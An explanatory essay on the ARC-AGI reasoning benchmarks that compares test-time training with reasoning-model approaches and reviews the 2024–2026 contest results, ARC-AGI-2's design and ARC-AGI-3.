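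This makes the distinction between changing weights and adding text partly a matter of how the computation is described, but it doesn't show that the two methods learn equally well. ΔW depends on a, so it generally changes from one token to the next, while test-time training optimizes a single change for the whole puzzle. The equivalence also holds for every prompt, including the ones on which GPT-4o scored 5%, so it doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1 and o3, which differ from it in the text they write for themselves.

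In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) predicted that test-time training, which updates a model's weights, would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their training. They expected it, or something derived from it, to be popular from 2026. They also foresaw that it would be harder than program search to build into commercial products. By early 2026, commercial reasoning models were well ahead of test-time training, at least on ARC-AGI-1.

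### What o3 might be doing

Chollet, a long-standing critic of language models, called the o3 preview result a "genuine breakthrough" and argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same result. In his view, o3 recombines what it has learned into a new program for each task, as test-time training does, but the program is a chain of thought written in plain language.

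Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy. Chollet also expected o3 to have serious difficulty with ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model that evaluates them, perhaps somewhat as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves. Chollet labelled this as conjecture. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the comparison to AlphaZero misguided in *OpenAI's o3* (2024), on the blog Interconnects. Lambert thought o3 was probably a single language model, trained with much more reinforcement learning, that answers a puzzle many times and submits the most common answer.

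The token counts fit Lambert's account rather well. Dividing the totals by the number of puzzles and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The larger run apparently repeated the same procedure 1,024 times instead of 6, which would also explain the 172-fold difference in computing power. Each sample could still have involved some kind of search.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also suggests that one model can check its own work. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's engineers had built an elaborate procedure around a version of o1. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs and ranked the groups, scoring 213 points. An early o3 later scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, with about 1,000 samples per problem and a very simple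 rule for choosing among them. It had learned to write a slow but reliable program to check a faster one, which OpenAI attributes to reinforcement learning. However, the model could run its code in the programming tests, and it is not clear that it could on ARC.

Chollet had two reservations about the approach. The first was that a chain of thought can't be run like code, so a model has to judge whether it is right, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. The second was that the method depends on people writing and labelling examples of reasoning, but this soon looked too strong. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, and it scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, against 15.8% for the related model R1, which was trained with them. In January 2025, ARC Prize concluded that human labels are unnecessary where a computer can readily check the answers.

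### The charge of trial and error

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. Every ARC rule, they say, combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring or recolouring, and a solver can check a candidate rule against the demonstration pairs before submitting anything. A machine can therefore try combinations until one fits, and they believe o3 did this on a massive scale.

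Most problems outside ARC don't allow this approach, because the solver has no ready-made list of operations and a mistake can do harm. Their examples are pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, which spoils the drink, and driving a car badly. They say that working out how to represent a problem is often the hard part, and that ARC's format already provides the representation.

Pfister and Jud's claim about o3 itself is the weak point, because they support it by quoting Chollet's description of the search, which was a guess. o3 also needed only six samples to score 75.7%. A 56,000-token chain of thought has room to try quite a few rules, but far fewer than blind search needs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's program-writing method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, so o3, however it works, is choosing its guesses far better than that method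 does.

Mitchell, who had first called the approach "brute-force compute", similarly conceded that heuristic search was a better term because a trained model guides the search. Mitchell still doubted that o3 or the 2024 winners had learned the abstractions that ARC is meant to test, and wanted to see them tried on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings.

Pfister and Jud's point about checking holds even if they are wrong about o3. Test-time training also relies on the demonstration pairs, since it has nothing to train on without worked examples.

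### The refinement loop

A year later, ARC Prize (2025) put all these methods under one heading, calling 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In their technical report on that year's contest, Chollet and colleagues define the loop as a process that repeatedly turns a program into a slightly better one, using a feedback signal, for one task at a time. A "program" here can be a network's weights or a passage of reasoning.

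| Method | What the loop improves | Where the feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | the model's weights | errors on the demonstration pairs |
| Reasoning models | a chain of thought | the model's own checks, or a separate verifier |
| Evolutionary program search | programs in Python or plain English | whether they reproduce the demonstration outputs |
| Outer programs ("harnesses") around a commercial model | the model's successive solutions | checks that the harness runs |

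The evidence of adaptation in reasoning models is text in which they identify their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, found that a solution broke one of the puzzle's constraints and re-examined it. Poetiq's harness, the best known, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% at nearly forty times the cost.

The idea explains why different systems improved over the same two years. They all use computing power on the puzzle at hand and use its examples to correct their errors. But it is a loose category. If o3 took a vote among independent samples, increasing their number from 6 to 1,024 was not refinement, because no sample drew on another. Any refinement happened within each chain of thought. The quality of the feedback also varies widely. Test-time training gets an exact error for every cell of a demonstration grid, while a reasoning model may misread the grid it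 is checking. Longer loops are not always useful either. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on it.

### When knowledge of the test leaks into reasoning

Chollet and colleagues think current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the model already contains enough knowledge about the domain and its answers can be checked. They contrast this with human reasoning, which they say is not tied to knowledge in the same way. They offer little support for the contrast, and people also tend to reason better about things they know.

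The first condition explains their warning that a model can overfit even secret puzzles if they resemble the public ones. A reasoning model can solve puzzles somewhat different from any it has seen, provided it knows the general domain, so a high score on ARC may not carry over to an unfamiliar domain. Chollet and colleagues believe this kind of overfitting is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether accidentally or deliberately.

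Their example is the colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. Given only grids of integers, the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's numbering. It would be very unlikely to match both colours by chance, so the model had evidently learned ARC's conventions in training and recognised the format.

That is good evidence that the model has seen ARC material, but only weak evidence that it had an unfair advantage. ARC's colour code appears in public code and in many papers, so a model trained on the internet could pick it up without anyone intending it. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal the rule of a secret puzzle. The more serious possibility is that the model has also learned the kinds of rules that ARC's designers like to use. The ARChitects' training data is public, so other researchers can retrain the system with parts of it removed, but only OpenAI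 and Google can run that experiment on o3 and Gemini.

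## Whether the gains carried over to ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but had harder rules, so it could test both readings of the 2024 results. A system that had learned to handle unfamiliar puzzles should keep much of its skill on the new set, while one that had fitted ARC-AGI-1 should lose most of it. At first, nearly every system lost almost all of its skill, but by December 2026 four contest teams had scored above 85%.

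### What the designers changed

Chollet and colleagues began work on the new set in late 2021. Most of their changes answer a known weakness of the old one.

| Weakness of ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search could solve many tasks | Rules with more parts, on larger and busier grids |
| Some tasks resembled patterns found elsewhere | Reviewers looked for pairs of tasks that one program could solve, and removed the overlap |
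| The evaluation sets differed in difficulty | Average human accuracy on the three sets differs by at most one percentage point |
| Contestants saw thousands of scores on the private set | The contest leaderboard uses the semi-private set, and private scores stay hidden until the end |
| A score alone hid the computing power behind it | The public leaderboard plots cost per task beside the score |

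ARC-AGI-2's defence against brute-force search seems to have worked, at least against older programs. Icecuber, the search program that won in 2020, fell from 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2. A better-guided search does less badly. Case and Danger report 13.33% on the public evaluation set for a program with no neural network, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

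Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several. In one of them, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key to the rest of the grid, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Counting holes and recolouring shapes are easy, but noticing that the rectangles stand for something is hard because the key exists only in this puzzle.

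In other tasks, a rule depends on context. For example, the colour of a shape's outline may determine whether the solver stacks it on the left or the right. Others require the solver to place objects one after another, with each position depending on the one before, so it is practically impossible to predict where the last object goes without working out the earlier positions.

### How people did

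ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every task solved. It kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. The often-quoted claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true because of how ARC Prize selected the tasks, and it applies to the panel as a whole, not to any one person.

Individuals solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted. ARC Prize's website gives an average of 60%, though a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that it isn't clear which tasks this figure covers. Participants' success was not clearly related to their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, which fits the designers' aim of requiring no specialised knowledge.

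ARC-AGI-2 tasks also take people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The tenfold difference is probably an overestimate, since the human study found an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

### The scores at launch

Chollet and colleagues list these semi-private scores as of May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
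|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, 2024 system | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, 2020 system | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The ARChitects' 2.5% amounts to three tasks out of 120. ARC Prize generally treats anything below 5% as noise, so the scores in the right-hand column can't be used to rank the systems.

The ARChitects' system solved only three puzzles on ARC-AGI-2, which is evidence against the more hopeful claims of 2024 that test-time training could recombine a model's knowledge into a program for almost any new puzzle.

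But the fall doesn't show that the ARChitects had merely fitted ARC-AGI-1. The released o3's score fell just as far, and OpenAI had not deliberately trained it on ARC. Scores could also fall this far because the rules have more steps, even if a solver is just as good at each step. Suppose a solver gets a one-step puzzle right 56% of the time. If a new puzzle needs six such steps, and success at each is independent, the solver gets it right 0.56⁶ of the time, or about 3%. This model is crude, but it shows why a score near zero on a harder test is weak evidence of how a system got its score on the easier one.

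The launch score also understated what the method could do. During the first months of the 2025 contest, the ARChitects improved their old system without changing its basic design. They trained it on more data and adapted it to each puzzle separately. They also sped up the depth-first search almost fivefold, which let them lower its cut-off from 17% to 7%, and scored candidates on 32 views instead of 8. By August it had reached 16.94% on the contest leaderboard, up from 2.5%. The team changed several things at once, and the 2025 contest also provided better processors, so we can't say which change mattered most, but the gain shows that the method was of some use on the new puzzles.

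### The 2025 contest

The contest drew 1,455 teams. The three leading entries all used test-time training, and running them cost about 20 cents per task.

| Team | Private set | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | A language model on the ARChitects' 2024 design, with much more synthetic data |
| ARChitects | 16.53% | A masked-diffusion model that revises its own output |
| MindsAI | 12.64% | Test-time training with many augmented views |

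Fourth place went to an entry with 6.67%.

According to ARC Prize, NVARC, a team from Nvidia, combined a language model with small recursive networks. The version of the language model that the team later released has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the team trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. At test time, the program trains a new LoRA adapter for each task on 128 augmented copies of the task's demonstration pairs, then searches for answers and ranks them much as the ARChitects' program did.

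NVIDIA explains that the synthetic puzzles left the final models needing only "to recognize and adapt patterns", which supports a sceptical reading of the result. The win shows that the ARChitects' design carried over to harder puzzles, but with the help of over a hundred thousand practice puzzles.

Systems with little outside knowledge did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle in front of it, fell from at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 to 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 7-million-parameter TRM from 45% to 8%, according to Chollet and colleagues. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against the synthetic-data objection on ARC-AGI-2.

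The ARChitects had meanwhile decided that their old design was inherently limited because it wrote a grid one cell at a time and could not go back to revise it. This caused trouble on puzzles where the whole layout has to fit together, and on simulations and diagonal lines. So for their final entry they used LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion language model, which starts from a blank grid and predicts every cell at once.

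Their main addition was a way to make this model improve its own guess. The network represents each colour as a vector, so colours can be mixed. For example, if the model gives a cell a 70% chance of being red and a 30% chance of being blue, the program can feed back a blend of the two instead of choosing one. It also adds the vector for "blank" to every cell. In training that vector marked the cells to fill in, and the team thinks it came to mean that a cell needs improvement. Each pass therefore revises the entire grid. The program makes 102 passes, with a fresh start halfway, and submits the two grids that come up most often.

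The final system also ran 128 steps of test-time training on each task, so it adapted in two ways. A second network had to predict the size of the output grid and was right about 85% of the time. The team expected a score of about 26%, based on tests on held-back public tasks. The system scored 21.67% on the leaderboard and then 16.53% on the private set. The ARChitects suspect some overfitting to the public tasks. The drop from the leaderboard to the private set could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of three to four points, but it may also be that puzzles equally hard for people are not equally hard for machines.

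### The 2026 contest

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, while closing the efficiency gap would take new science. The first judgement held up well, but the second looks too pessimistic because several teams reached 85% within the contest's computing limits by the end of the year.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gave the Grand Prize to the top score because this was the set's last official contest.

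It is not yet known whether any of these four systems updated its weights during the test. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but test-time adaptation also includes search and long chains of thought. Winners must publish their code, so this should be known soon.

Faisal mentions a smaller result that bears on the role of prior knowledge. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest leaderboard, higher than any 2025 contest entry, though it was about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's language model. Training from scratch means the model had no general language training, but it may have been trained on synthetic puzzles.

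The best commercial score is higher than Chen's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes ARC Prize's figure of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The two scores are not directly comparable because Chen's system ran on the private tasks under the contest's limits, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks without those limits.

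### Three models on the same four processors

Nguyen and Trinh compared methods more fairly, running three open models under contest conditions, with no internet, four Nvidia L4 processors and at most twelve hours for all 240 hidden tasks. They made 189 runs, and all their scores are for the 120 semi-private tasks.

| Model | What adapts to the puzzle | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC 4B, as released | weights | 28.96% | mean of 4 |
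| NVARC 4B, with further training and better scheduling | weights | 33.06% | mean of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | chain of thought | 44.03% | best single run |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | chain of thought | 56.67% | best single run |

Choosing the best run slightly inflates the reasoning models' scores. Repeated runs of the same NVARC configuration had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. With that much variation, the best of five runs would typically beat the average by about 2.3 points, which is far less than the gaps of 11 and 24 points.

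Variation of this size also matters for Case and Danger's claim that search and neural networks work better together. Their program scored 31.53% on the leaderboard when combined with NVARC's solution, only about two and a half points above the average for NVARC alone, so the gain may be luck.

Both kinds of adaptation raised scores considerably. When Nguyen and Trinh removed test-time training and the search from the NVARC pipeline, and had Qwen3.8-27B choose among sampled answers, the score fell to 10.42%. They removed both parts together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weight updates. The evidence for reasoning is clearer, because ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B with the same weights at each reasoning setting. Without a time limit, it scored 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest effort.

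Most of the reasoning models' improvement under the time limit came from using the time better. The twelve-hour limit allows Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens for each test input, and many attempts ran out of tokens before finishing. In one offline test, 62% of the attempts that finished were right, compared with 8% of those that the program cut off. Harder puzzles take longer, which explains part of the difference. Starting a long first attempt at every input before starting any second attempt raised the score by about seven points.

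The reasoning models also used the demonstration pairs, but to check answers rather than to train. After Qwen3.8-27B produced a grid, the program prompted it to write the rule as a Python function and ran that function on the demonstrations. If the function reproduced all of them, its output took priority. In one test, 37 functions passed, and 27 of them gave the right answer to the test input. Flash-Next could also run a candidate function up to twice during its reasoning to see where the function went wrong.

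Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, all of which take up memory, though it uses only 6 billion for each token. Its layers consist of 512 small networks called experts, which Nguyen and Trinh cut to 296. This pruning freed enough memory for the model to work on many more puzzles at once. Pruning, together with changes to the prompts and the schedule, raised the model's score from 25% to the mid-fifties.

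The experiment shows that in late 2026 someone with four modest processors and twelve hours could do better with a reasoning model than with the best test-time-trained model from the previous year's contest. It doesn't show that changing weights is a worse way to adapt than writing text, because the reasoning models are far larger than NVARC's and had much broader training, which may have included ARC puzzles. Neither of the two winning configurations updates its weights during the test, so the experiment also leaves open how well a reasoning model could do with test-time training added.

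### More practice puzzles did not help

Nguyen and Trinh had set out to improve NVARC's model with better synthetic data. They built 12,000 rules and checked that each behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of test grids. They generated 95,993 tasks from these rules, rejecting any that a simple shortcut could solve.

The synthetic tasks did not help. Further training on 1,920 real ARC records raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, while six models whose further training included synthetic tasks scored between 26.53% and 29.31%. Running such a model alongside the best one did not raise the average either.

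One experiment shows that a model can get much better at the kind of puzzle it trains on without improving on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers trained NVARC's model on 36,000 tasks from another generator, built on 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new tasks from the same generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it got 9 of 47 answers right before this training and 8 after.

The result counts against the idea that enough ARC-like practice of any kind will raise a score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It doesn't mean that synthetic data is useless, since NVARC's model had trained on about 94,000 synthetic puzzles before the experiment began. The new tasks also differed from real ones in obvious ways. In the 95,993-task set, for example, the output grid has the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

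### The 2024 forecast

In 2024, Chollet and colleagues forecast that test-time training would become the main technique for unfamiliar tasks. The forecast was right for the 2025 contest but has done poorly for commercial models, whose gains on ARC came from reasoning in text. Whether it holds for small open systems depends partly on what the 2026 winners' code contains, though Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that reasoning models had the advantage there too. The forecast also included methods derived from test-time training. If every refinement loop is treated as such a method, the forecast could be counted as correct, but it would be so broad that it predicted very little.

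The forecast's broader idea, that a model with fixed weights answering quickly would not be enough, has held up much better. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scores 1.5%, about what the 2024 systems scored when ARC-AGI-2 launched.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver all the evidence at the start, so ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test exploration, planning and memory as well. It is a set of interactive games with no stated rules or goal. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard test set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. He also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next. Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.
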